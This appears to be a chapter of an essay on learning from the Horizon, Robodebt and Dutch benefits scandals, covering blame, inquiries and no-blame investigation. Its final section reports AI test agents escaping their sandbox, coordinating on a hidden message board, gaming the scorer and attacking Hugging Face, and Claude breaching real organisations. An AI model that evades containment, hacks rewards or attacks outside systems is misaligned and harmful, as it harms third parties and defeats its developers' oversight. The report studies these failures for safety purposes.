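The last of Turner's stages is the hardest to observe because it is a change in what people believe. Casey and Maley (2025), in *Robodebt and the limits of learning*, looked for an early sign of it by sending freedom of information requests to all 113 Australian government agencies that employ public servants. They asked what each agency's leaders had told staff about Robodebt between July 2023, when the Royal Commission reported, and December 2023. They counted an agency as silent if it only forwarded the letters that the heads of the public service sent to everyone.

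Three agencies were exempt, and 50 of the other 110 had not communicated anything of their own to staff. Those 50 employed more than 45,000 people, over a quarter of the public service. Departments did best, with 13 of 16 communicating, compared with 11 of 29 among the more independent corporate bodies.

Leaders in 27 agencies discussed procedures such as record-keeping and legal advice, and leaders in 29 discussed culture, such as whether staff could bring bad news to their managers. Casey and Maley regard the basic cause of Robodebt as over-responsiveness, meaning that senior officials put ministers' wishes above legality and the public, but only four departments raised this. The first letter from the heads of the service, sent on 10 July, did not mention errors or harm, and five of its 21 sentences were about how investigators would deal with individuals.

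Some leaders took the matter seriously. The head of the National Library, which has nothing to do with welfare debts, asked herself in front of her staff whether she would listen if someone reported something disturbing. Two of the most active departments had each recruited a senior lawyer from the departments that ran Robodebt. The Department of Defence, which employed Kathryn Campbell when the report came out, sent its staff nothing. These cases are suggestive, but too few to prove that experiencing a scandal helps people spread its lessons.

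Casey and Maley treat silence as a message that an agency had nothing to learn. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, since the head of the Australian Submarine Agency could reasonably have thought the central letters were enough. Six months is also a short time, and an email about culture doesn't show that anyone behaved differently afterwards. Casey worked at Social Services during Robodebt, though not on the scheme. Still, the method fairly tests the weaker claim that the lesson spread on its own, which it did not.

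Procedural change went further, and the University of Sydney reports that the government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations in full or in principle. This fits Turner's view that inquiries turn a vague problem into a well-defined one that people can write rules about, as the 1969 law did for tips. Rules for budget papers are easier to write than rules that address officials' desire to please a minister. *Man-made disasters* (Pidgeon and O'Leary, 2000) names difficulties with information and the politics of blame as two common barriers to learning.

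Readjustment was incomplete elsewhere too. Forty years after the slide, McLean's *Aberfan* listed lessons that Britain had still not learned, including that regulators must not share the culture of the industries they regulate. Over half of postmasters surveyed for the Horizon inquiry still reported unexplained shortfalls, according to Lloyd, and the Post Office had made serious mistakes in trying to replace the system.

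The Australian tribunal had not published its first-tier decisions, so its rulings against Robodebt reached only the department and the person who had appealed, not other people with the same kind of debt or their lawyers. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the decisions. According to Casey and Maley, the tribunal wrote that it should keep its policy of not publishing and consider other ways to get the same benefits.

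## Who was blamed for the systems' errors

When Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits system produced wrong results, the agencies running them blamed the people affected. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes one version of this. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can protect the technology in the same way, by absorbing the legal and moral blame when the whole system fails.

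### Air France Flight 447

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that measurement, so it disconnected, leaving the pilots in control without the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pointing it down. Another pushed it down, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

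The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid and the warning started again, so lowering the nose seemed to be a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators listed the crew's responses, the training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

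Elish finds that the rules also tend to put the blame on the pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under those rules. She doesn't claim that the crew flew well, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer.

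Her cases have three conditions in common:

1. Someone is nominally responsible for what the system does.
2. That person has limited control over it, or too little information to use the control they have.
3. After a failure, the blame settles on that person and the technology is still thought to be sound.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. The manufacturer got the blame, not the technicians. Elish points out that the accidents emerged slowly, that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the machine had failed to do what its designers intended. Horizon had bugs too, so by her reasoning the blame there should also have fallen on the software.

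### What postmasters had agreed to

Postmasters ran their branches as small businesses, often inside a shop, and the Post Office required them to use Horizon. The standard contract made a postmaster "responsible for all losses caused through his own negligence, carelessness or error". Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.3) “Common Issues”*, gave these words their ordinary meaning and held that postmasters owed nothing unless they or their assistants were at fault. He noted that another clause made them "strictly responsible" for keeping cash and stock safe, and that the clause on losses did not use those words.

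Postmasters' contracts made them responsible for their own errors, but in practice the Post Office also held them responsible for Horizon's. It maintained that any shortfall on Horizon was real, that the postmaster had caused it by mistake or dishonesty, and that the postmaster had to pay unless they could prove otherwise.

Some postmasters had never seen the clause. Alan Bates had not received the full contract when he agreed to take his branch in 1998. Mrs Stubbs agreed to take over her branch the day after her husband, the previous postmaster, died, and nobody showed her any terms about losses. A later contract, which two of the six lead claimants signed in 2014, went further and made postmasters "fully liable" for any loss of cash or stock, however it occurred. After the judgment, the Post Office's *Common Issues Judgment Summary* recorded that liability under the contracts again depended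 on fault.

### What they could see and whom they could ask

A postmaster could enter transactions, count the cash and print a record on till rolls, which were hard to search. The Post Office had reports, management information and audit data that postmasters did not have. Postmasters could see that the figures did not match the cash in the safe, but often could not find out why. Bates, who had worked with computers before, asked for more training and was told he was not entitled to any.

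Branch staff could still call the helpline. According to Collins, in *Shedding new light on the Post Office Horizon controversy?*, it took 1.5 million calls in three years, or roughly 43 per year for each of about 11,500 branches. Many must have been routine, but Collins reasonably reads the number as a possible sign that branch staff did not understand the system. Mrs Stubbs called repeatedly and kept her own paper records, but was still suspended and locked out of her branch after 27 years there. The claimants also said the Post Office had told them that nobody else was having such difficulties. The Post Office could most easily have learned from its helpline that this was untrue.

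Postmasters also had no effective representative. Fraser found that their national federation was not independent, because it relied on the Post Office for funding, which it could lose if it damaged the Post Office's reputation. Pilots are better represented. Collins notes that American pilots formed their union partly because they thought the government blamed them automatically after every major incident.

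### How convictions protected Horizon

For years the Post Office called Horizon "robust", often in reply to postmasters' complaints (Henderson Chambers, *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, 2020). Each conviction seemed to confirm the claim. The Court of Appeal described this self-reinforcing pattern in its 2021 ruling, and a later judgment, *Approved Judgement between Roger Allen and Others and Post Office Limited*, quotes the passage.

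Civil cases had a similar effect. Lee Castleton disputed a claim for £27,000. The judge thought it "inescapable" that Horizon was working properly, and Castleton was left with costs of £321,000 and filed for bankruptcy the following year. His case could deter other postmasters from contesting smaller sums. In 2015, after a BBC program about the complaints, the Post Office still insisted that there was no evidence of computer faults causing losses, but that there was evidence of "user actions, including dishonest conduct".

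Postmasters therefore meet all three conditions, despite the resemblance to the Therac-25. I suspect the difference lies in who investigated. The Post Office investigated postmasters itself, whereas the radiation technicians did not answer to the company that built their machine. Timing also mattered, because Horizon's faults came to light slowly across the network, but each shortfall appeared at one branch on one day, with the postmaster as the obvious suspect. Elish mentions in passing that an organization's structure can prevent misplaced blame. Horizon is a reason to give that structure more weight than whether the technology worked as designed.

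### Recipients and parents

People on Australian benefits did not operate Robodebt, but the department left them to correct its data and could attribute a false debt to their failure to respond. A Dutch case more closely resembles that of an operator blamed for something outside their control, although it involved no automated system. A childminding agency had claimed a benefit in the name of a mother of five. She was nominally responsible for the benefit but had no control over the agency's account, and she was held liable when the fraud came out.

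The concept of a moral crumple zone would lose most of its meaning if it covered these recipients and parents. It requires an operator whose supposed mistake explains the system's failure. Human Services accused recipients of owing money, not of misusing its software. The public barely knew about the Dutch risk model, so it had no reputation that blaming parents could protect.

Both cases are better described as a reversed burden of proof. Normally, whoever claims that someone owes money has to show it, but Robodebt and the Dutch reclaims left the accused to show that they did not owe it. The Court of Appeal described the Horizon prosecutions in the same terms, according to Judiciary UK's *Hamilton Others v Post Office summary* (2021). Postmasters therefore suffered both things, which is perhaps why their case is the most extreme.

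When people must prove they don't owe money, the error rate depends on how well innocent people keep records. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agency flags 1,000 people, 300 of whom owe money, and raises a debt against everyone who cannot prove otherwise. If 40% of the other 700 can still find their payslips, 280 clear themselves and 420 do not, so 420 of the agency's 720 debts (58%) are false. If the agency asked the same people about last month instead of a year long past, and 90% of the 700 could find their payslips, 70 of its 370 debts (19%) would be false.

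Putting the burden of proof on the individual can be fair. People who apply for a benefit normally have to show that they qualify, because they know their own circumstances. Whether this is fair depends on who can get the evidence. Dutch parents had their own bank statements, so asking them for proof of payment was reasonable as long as officials said which documents they wanted. In the 2014 agency investigation, officials did not. In Robodebt, employers often had the payslips, and officers used to ask employers for them. Postmasters were worst off, because the evidence was in Fujitsu's records.

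### Frontline staff

On paper, officials who worked with the systems look like better candidates for blame than recipients or parents. A Dutch official reviewing a high-scoring application had to decide whether it was fraudulent without knowing what had raised the score. The debt collectors who refused payment plans had been misinformed about what the "1x1" tick meant. Both the reviewing officials and the debt collectors were nominally responsible but had limited control.

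Front-line staff mostly escaped blame, however. Recipients no doubt took out some of their anger on whoever answered the phone, but the inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands criticized senior officials, ministers, parliament and the courts. That is consistent with Elish's remark that crumple zones tend to form immediately after a publicized accident. By the time these scandals became public, investigators had years of documents to trace decisions upward. Staff would be more exposed to blame if a single automated decision caused a sudden, visible disaster and the file had an official's signature on it. For this reason, Elish warns against assuming that a "human in the loop" is a safeguard.

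### What blame did to error reports

An error report is useful only if it reaches someone who can fix the error. Once the Post Office classed a shortfall as theft or carelessness, it went to investigators whose job was to recover money. Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as ‘enemies’* describes a 2013 report on these investigators by Ron Warmington, a forensic accountant whose firm the Post Office had hired to look into postmasters' complaints. He found them "overwhelmingly focused on obtaining an admission of false accounting", because a conviction for that offence was a fairly cheap way to get the money back. They paid little attention when postmasters mentioned odd transactions. No investigator in the cases he had examined recorded that there might be a systemic problem, although unconnected postmasters were making similar allegations.

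Warmington had not interviewed the investigators, and he knew mainly the cases of people who had complained, so his sample probably overstates how badly investigators treated people in general. Some shortfalls were surely theft, and an organization that handles that much cash has to look for it. But his point about the missing records doesn't depend on the sample being typical, because several similar allegations were enough to justify asking an engineer.

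Blame also discourages people from reporting at all. Fraser noted that some claimants paid with their own money although they did not accept that their accounts were wrong. A postmaster who quietly covered a false shortfall removed the evidence of it, and the Post Office's books showed a loss made good. Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) argues that the Post Office noted the profit without asking why the numbers did not add up. Freeths acted for the claimants, so it is not neutral, but the accounting point is right. In Robodebt, likewise, a false debt that someone paid looked exactly like a recovered overpayment.

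The Post Office made the harm worse by treating every case as unique. It told the High Court that no common theme connected the claimants and that the lead cases should not count as representative. Collins compares this with the Boeing 737, whose manufacturer argued that three rudder incidents had no common cause and pointed to the pilots. American investigators kept collecting reports of rudder trouble, even when they could not link it to an accident. They eventually found that a jammed valve could turn the rudder the opposite way to the pilot's command, and Boeing changed the design. Nobody outside Fujitsu and the Post Office could investigate Horizon this way.

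### Deliberate blame

Elish's definition of a "crumple zone" covers people who take the blame "accidentally or intentionally", so it doesn't rule out malice. A critic could still object that the term makes blame sound like a side effect of design, as if nobody had chosen to charge Seema Misra. Elish's wording gives that impression in places. She writes that features of a system "may inadvertently take advantage of human operators", and insists that the concept is more than another word for a scapegoat.

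I think the better reply is that a crumple zone, unlike a scapegoat, is a position rather than a particular person. If the Post Office had replaced a postmaster, the next one would have had the same contract, terminal and prosecutor. That made deliberate blame easy, because an investigator could rely on the figures without inventing anything against a postmaster. It also means dismissing a vindictive investigator would not have protected the next postmaster for long.

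The concept cannot identify who chose to blame postmasters while knowing better. Someone who sincerely trusted Horizon may have made much the same mistake as the American newspapers made about the pilots, but anyone who had read Simon Clarke's advice could not use that defence. Post Office chair Nigel Railton has conceded that "lots of people made choices over two decades". By July 2026 Williams had sent warning letters to the people he intends to criticize in Volumes 2 and 3. They have a legal right to see the substance of the criticism and answer it before he publishes.

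## Public inquiries compared with no-blame safety investigations

Williams has to warn people before he criticizes them because a public inquiry can judge how they behaved. A no-blame investigation aims only to prevent recurrence, so it does not assign fault or liability. Aviation has used such investigations for decades, but none of the three governments set one up to explain its scandal.

### How a no-blame investigation works

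The aviation rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes investigates, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it can send representatives. Annex 13 sets out roughly these steps:

1. Investigators secure the wreckage and recorders and interview witnesses.
2. They send the other countries a preliminary report within 30 days.
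3. They can recommend urgent action at any stage.
4. The other countries have 60 days to comment on a draft of the final report.
5. The investigators publish the final report, if possible within 12 months, giving causes and contributing factors.
6. A country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to reply, stating what it will do or why it will do nothing.

Governments should not release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than safety investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Police can investigate the same crash, but separately.

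A no-blame report can still be very critical. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, Dekker's example of drift. Its "probable cause" included the airline's insufficient lubrication of the tail screw, and it listed the airline's longer maintenance intervals, and the regulator's approval of them, as contributing factors. The board did not decide who should pay or go to prison, and American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it rates each reply as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up.

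England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has done similar work in health care since October 2023. The law restricts disclosure of what staff tell its investigators, and even a coroner has to apply to the High Court for that material. In 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission. Because the Commission regulates health providers and can prosecute them, staff might reasonably be less frank with investigators who worked for it.

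The Dutch Safety Board works across many sectors and wrote the accident report on the Moerdijk explosion that Leveson analyzed. Dutch law keeps statements made to the Board out of court. In 2021 it reported on security breaches through flaws in Citrix software, so such a body can investigate software. But its work usually starts from a distinct event, and there isn't one when a benefits agency makes excessive demands for years.

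### The British statutory inquiry

The Horizon inquiry started in September 2020 as a non-statutory review. The Institute for Government explains that such reviews cannot compel witnesses or take evidence under oath. The government later converted the Horizon review into a statutory inquiry, which can do both. The inquiry held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*.

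The Post Office inquiry's power to compel witnesses did not extend abroad. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's general counsel from 2015 to 2019, lives in Australia and is not a British national. She gave a written statement but refused to testify, even by video link, although the inquiry had offered to pay for her travel. According to Computer Weekly, Williams said he had "no adequate means of compelling" her. He could compare her statement with documents from the time, but nobody could question her about the differences. The solicitors' regulator has since brought disciplinary proceedings against her for failing to cooperate, and a tribunal has certified that there is a case to answer.

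Witnesses in Britain had to attend but could decline to answer questions that might incriminate them. Fujitsu's former expert witness asked for an assurance that prosecutors would not use his evidence against him. Williams declined to request one, but the witness still testified.

The inquiry had spent about £80 million by April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2026). In the Law Gazette's breakdown of the £26.2 million spent in 2023–24, about 70% went on the inquiry's own lawyers, those representing participants and those reviewing documents. BBC News' *Post Office spent £132m defending itself at inquiry* reports that the Post Office had separately spent £132 million of public money by March 2024. The inquiry itself had probably spent a little over £50 million by then.

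### The Australian Royal Commission and the anti-corruption commission

Holmes's inquiry took less than 11 months, from August 2022 to July 2023, and the government set aside A$30 million for it. She could compel documents and testimony. Witnesses could not refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination, but courts could not use their answers against them. She held 303 hours of hearings and examined 958,000 documents, according to The New Daily (2024), and referred people to the federal police, the NACC, the public service's disciplinary body and a lawyers' association. She wanted the chapter on the referrals sealed to avoid prejudicing later court cases, according to a statement from the Attorney-General's Department.

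The NACC's part took much longer. In April 2024 a deputy commissioner decided to take no action, and the NACC explained that an investigation was "unlikely" to produce significant new evidence (The New Daily, 2024). After many complaints, the inspector who oversees the NACC found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six people. A retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision, and the investigation, Operation Myrtleford, began in April 2025. The NACC published its report in March 2026, 32 months after Holmes had referred the six.

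The NACC questioned the six and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days. Its statute allows a public hearing only in exceptional circumstances and when it is in the public interest. Deputy Commissioner Kilgour thought a Royal Commission referral was not exceptional, and that public hearings might prejudice a prosecution or unfairly harm witnesses. She could not have known then that nobody would be prosecuted. The Point reports that Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, wants the NACC to be able to hold public hearings whenever they are in the public interest.

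The NACC had doubted that it would find new evidence, and it was partly right. The documents it demanded from the two departments were largely copies of ones it already had. PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded any instruction to leave its final report unfinished. The hearings did produce new evidence, including the admissions that prosecutors could not use. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that this protection, called use immunity, always accompanies the power to make people answer. The state learns what happened but gives up the right to use people's answers to punish them.

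### The Dutch parliamentary inquiries

The first Dutch inquiry took about five months, from July to December 2020. Members of parliament questioned ministers and officials in public and under oath. The second, a full parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, took about two years, until February 2024. Both inquiries could demand documents and compel witnesses to testify, and Dutch law generally prevents courts from using that testimony as evidence.

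Neither was meant to decide what should happen to individual officials. In January 2021 the Public Prosecution Service declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration, partly because the State has immunity under Dutch law. The main sanction was therefore political, and the cabinet resigned four weeks after the first report. It also promised to publish the officials' advice behind the letters and bills it sends to parliament.

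| | Hearings | Can a court use a witness's answers against them? | Time to final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air accident investigation | Mostly private interviews | Usually not | Target of 12 months |
| British inquiry | Public | Yes, but witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves | More than six years, unfinished |
| Royal Commission | Public | No | Under 11 months |
| NACC | Private | Not in a criminal trial | 11 months, after a delay of 21 months |
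| Dutch parliamentary inquiries | Public | Generally not | About five months, then about two years |

### Speed

British inquiries completed since 2005 have taken between 7 and 99 months, according to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament, so the Horizon inquiry is slow but not exceptional. In summer 2025, Williams expected to finish the remaining five volumes in about a year. He underestimated the evidence, and the warning letters then added months. The report may appear in early 2027, according to UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which relays a BBC report.

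Air accident investigators often finish late too, and the Flight 261 investigation took nearly three years. Their more important advantage is that they publish preliminary reports and can make urgent recommendations before they have a full explanation. If an independent body had investigated the Horizon fault that affected about 60 branches in 2010, even a short preliminary note might have reached defense lawyers while prosecutions continued. Williams did something similar by publishing his recommendations on redress first.

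Keeping safety and criminal investigations separate also matters for speed. Rowe notes that the police will set out their timetable only after the inquiry's final report. The journalist Nick Wallis writes in Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) that the police are waiting for the report before recommending charges, for reasons he thinks do not bear scrutiny. There may be good legal reasons to wait, but victims, witnesses and suspects are getting older.

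### Candor and access to documents

No-blame investigation rests on the idea that people tell the truth more readily when it can't be used against them. The scandals only partly support this. Mark Withnell had immunity before both Australian inquiries, but he changed his account of averaging between them. Immunity did not protect him from other dangers, such as losing his reputation or having to admit to himself what he had done. A no-blame investigator would also have kept his name out of the report. That might have helped, although by then he had eight years of explanations to defend.

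The idea is more convincing for junior staff who made honest mistakes or were afraid to speak up. These probably include the Fujitsu engineers who worked around faults, the compliance officers who thought averaging was lawful, and the Dutch debt collectors who misread the tick. According to The Point, Australian public servants have admitted to not reporting at least 554 instances of corruption they witnessed. Staff who stay silent about a colleague's corruption may well do the same about a colleague's mistake.

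Public inquiries were good at obtaining documents. Holmes obtained the cabinet papers, which are normally secret, and Williams obtained material that the Post Office had kept from defendants for years. Both relied on legal compulsion, and an investigator relying only on goodwill would have done worse. But compulsion cannot recover what officials avoided writing down, as the NACC found when it searched for an instruction to PwC.

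### Justice for victims

Public inquiries gave victims a larger role than an air accident investigation would have. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction*, Williams gave the lawyers of affected postmasters a significant role in all aspects of the inquiry. He also put the postmasters' suffering at the front of his report. A restorative justice program for postmasters and their families is now running, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

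The American air safety board, by contrast, lets the airline, the manufacturer and often the pilots' union contribute technical experts, but excludes anyone representing claimants or insurers. Under the same rule, experts from Fujitsu and the Post Office could have helped establish the facts, but the postmasters' lawyers would have been excluded. The postmasters could have taken part as operators, as pilots do, but they had no independent union. A no-blame body for government systems would therefore need to give the people affected their own experts.

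None of the inquiries satisfied the demand for punishment. The Australian Greens called the NACC's result "a slap on the wrist". Both officials the NACC found corrupt had retired.

### What happens to recommendations

A public inquiry usually closes after it reports, leaving others to check whether anything changed. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* summarizes the September 2026 report on a hospital in Chester where Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering babies, had worked. The inquiry found that most recommendations from 30 years of health service inquiries had not been implemented, and called for independent monitoring.

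Britain has begun to follow up inquiry recommendations better. Williams set a deadline of 10 October 2025 for answers to his first volume, and the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) replied to each recommendation. The government now tracks the recommendations on a public dashboard, first published in March 2026 and updated that October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026). This makes inaction easier to see, but the government assesses its own progress, whereas the American safety board judges the replies to its recommendations.

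Australia has the same weakness. Kilgour relied on the prime minister's department to tell her that the government had carried out the recommendations relevant to her case, apart from a few on government lawyers. Holmes proposed ending the blanket exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information law, which would have let outsiders check budget papers themselves, but the government rejected the proposal.

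The same kind of harm can also continue elsewhere after procedures change. According to The Point, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. The last of these cancellations came a year after the Royal Commission reported. A body with a permanent staff could have asked whether the lessons of Robodebt applied to cancellations as well as debts.

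### The case for a standing investigator of government automation

The best reason for a permanent body is that it could act during the incubation period, whereas an inquiry normally starts only after a scandal. Its engineers and lawyers could also learn how such systems fail across agencies. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar body, a National Algorithms Safety Board, to review plans, monitor systems in use and analyze failures. Winfield and Jirotka, who study the ethics of robots, have proposed an "ethical black box" to record a robot's sensor data and decisions, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. Horizon kept only sparse logs of what its most privileged users did, which shows why such records matter.

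Everyone notices an air crash, but a false debt looks like a real one, so the law would have to specify when the body must look. Three possible triggers are:

- a software fault that recurs after someone has noted and closed it
- a second tribunal ruling against the same method of calculation
- an ombudsman's finding that an agency treated a whole group unfairly

The first trigger would have applied to Horizon by early 2013, the second to Robodebt in 2017 and the third to the Dutch affair in August 2017. These matches are made with hindsight, and the same triggers would also catch many minor problems. A sensible body would close most cases after a few days' work, and would sometimes close a case it should have pursued.

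The same gap exists in AI. Outside groups reported on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, but had no statutory powers and depended on the access they were given. Aviation investigators would regard that as a serious weakness, however good the reports were.

### The case against it where officials lied

Australia's Ombudsman was already an independent reviewer that did not look for culprits, and officials misled it about Robodebt. They could mislead a no-blame body in the same way, and critics would find a favorable report from specialists even harder to challenge.

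The Post Office had hired independent investigators, Ron Warmington's firm Second Sight. According to Computer Weekly's timeline, the Post Office closed the working group overseeing the investigation in March 2015, a day before a potentially damaging report. It dismissed the firm around that time. The investigators were competent, but they worked for the organization they were investigating. A statute could make investigators independent, but it would not solve the problem of witnesses who are prepared to lie.

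Protection can also make crimes harder to prosecute, because if an official confesses only in a protected interview, prosecutors may never have enough evidence to convict. Operation Myrtleford is the obvious example, but it doesn't prove that immunity prevented a conviction, because the officials might have admitted nothing in a police interview. The Thirlwall report warns more directly that external reviews cannot replace a referral to the police when people suspect deliberate harm. Managers in Chester had used personnel procedures instead, while senior doctors were warning them.

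Another objection is that officials could use the "no blame" label to avoid a public inquiry. They would have a strong incentive to propose a confidential technical review instead, and a minister could describe that choice as a modern approach to safety.

### Splitting the tasks

Aviation safety investigators refer suspected deliberate acts to other authorities. Annex 13 requires investigators who suspect unlawful interference with an aircraft to alert the security authorities immediately. In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation can take over the lead when the evidence suggests an intentional crime.

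Governments could do the same with automated systems. One body would establish how a system produced wrong results and recommend changes, and a second would decide whether anyone had committed misconduct. Four rules would make the division workable:

1. Both bodies get the logs, emails, contracts and code, and only witness statements are protected.
2. The first body must tell the second when the records suggest that someone knowingly gave false information, without handing over the interviews.
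3. Lying to the first body is an offense, and its immunity does not cover the lie.
4. Neither body waits for the other to publish.

The NACC has shown that the necessary separation is practical. To avoid conflicts of interest, it put a barrier between the Myrtleford team and the rest of its staff, and its solicitors put one between themselves and colleagues who had worked on other Robodebt cases.

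In the Horizon case, the first body would have done most of the work on events up to July 2013, when the Post Office received Simon Clarke's advice. Because the advice was a document, both bodies would have had it under the first rule, and the second could have asked who read it and what they did next. Lawyers might have claimed legal privilege over it, so the statute would have to override that privilege, as the law does for the NACC. For Robodebt, the first body could have investigated the averaging and left Withnell's assurance to the second.

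The division would work less well for the Dutch affair, where most of the harm came from the law and its interpretation rather than from a lie or a technical fault. A safety investigator might have shown the effect of all-or-nothing reclaims years earlier, but it would have had no authority to say that ministers and members of parliament had wanted the wrong thing. A misconduct body would have found no misconduct in passing a bad law. Judging those choices required a public hearing where politicians had to answer for them, and the first Dutch inquiry held one within five months.

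## Whether frontier AI developers are coming to accept warning signs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can use tools, so it can run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI staff had seen some of the behavior behind the attack about six weeks earlier, much as NASA engineers saw damaged O-rings long before the Challenger disaster. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, may therefore be normalizing deviance in Vaughan's sense.

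### What OpenAI assumed, noticed and did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test without its commercial safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. Safety therefore depended on the test environment, which was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

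OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers. METR thinks the agents were mainly seeking information about the automated scorer so they could trick it into passing them.

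OpenAI's staff saw warnings on three occasions before the attack:

| 2026 | What staff saw | What they did | What OpenAI's report leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing on record | Whether the team told anyone |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | Advised that the test could continue | Their reasons |
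| July 5 | Agents had taken control of an internal server, which had crashed | Took the server offline, repaired the weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 | Who approved the restart, and on what criteria |

OpenAI admits that during the July repair, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see its significance. Its on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier. Vaughan would call this structural secrecy, because information inside the company had not reached the people deciding whether to restart. OpenAI was also reading its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly in agents that wrote code for its staff, not in research runs like this one. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, though OpenAI's engineers now know what to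 look for.

The damaged server was a decoy in Turner's sense. The responders fixed the weaknesses they found, but OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed, and repairing the server could not undo what the model had learned. On July 8, the day after testing resumed, agents running that model set up a new board by a different method.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public a day later (OpenAI, 2026).

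### Vaughan's sequence applied to OpenAI

In Vaughan's sequence, people see a signal, formally acknowledge the added risk, review the evidence, formally accept the risk and carry on. The June 27 decision matches the beginning and end of this sequence, since responders saw a signal, looked into it and let the test run. But OpenAI has not shown that anyone recorded a higher risk or asked a more senior person to accept it, and one judgment by on-call staff is not enough to establish a norm.

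The July repair is a better match, because staff opened a formal incident, investigated and then resumed. But they tightened access first, so they did not become more tolerant of the problem they had identified. They kept tolerating the agents' cooperation only because the people in charge didn't know about it. That is closer to Turner's missed warning than to Vaughan's accepted one.

The responders' messages from June 27 would help distinguish normalization from inexperience. If they wrote that agents often did this sort of thing, that would support normalization, whereas a message such as "we don't know what this is, but it's only a test" would suggest inexperience. OpenAI has not published the messages, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's response.

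Developers are more likely to have normalized reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem that affects every current frontier model. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating had increased as training went on. Some of the agents' attempts to probe off-limits systems had earned rewards, which made further attempts more likely. Like O-ring erosion, reward hacking was a familiar and usually harmless anomaly that engineers studied and mostly fixed one case at a time.

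NASA's engineers went further and calculated how much erosion was safe, which led them to accept it. Nothing OpenAI has published shows an equivalent calculation before July. OpenAI now plans to set severity thresholds for when staff must contain a model at once, correct it during training, or leave the correction until the next training run. Explicit thresholds are better than leaving the decision to whoever is on call. But NASA's 0.090 inches was also an explicit threshold, and it became a reason not to worry about smaller amounts of erosion. People would need to check whether OpenAI raises its thresholds when models start to exceed them.

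### Breaches that Anthropic had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. These runs affected three organizations, and the earliest dated from April. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment.

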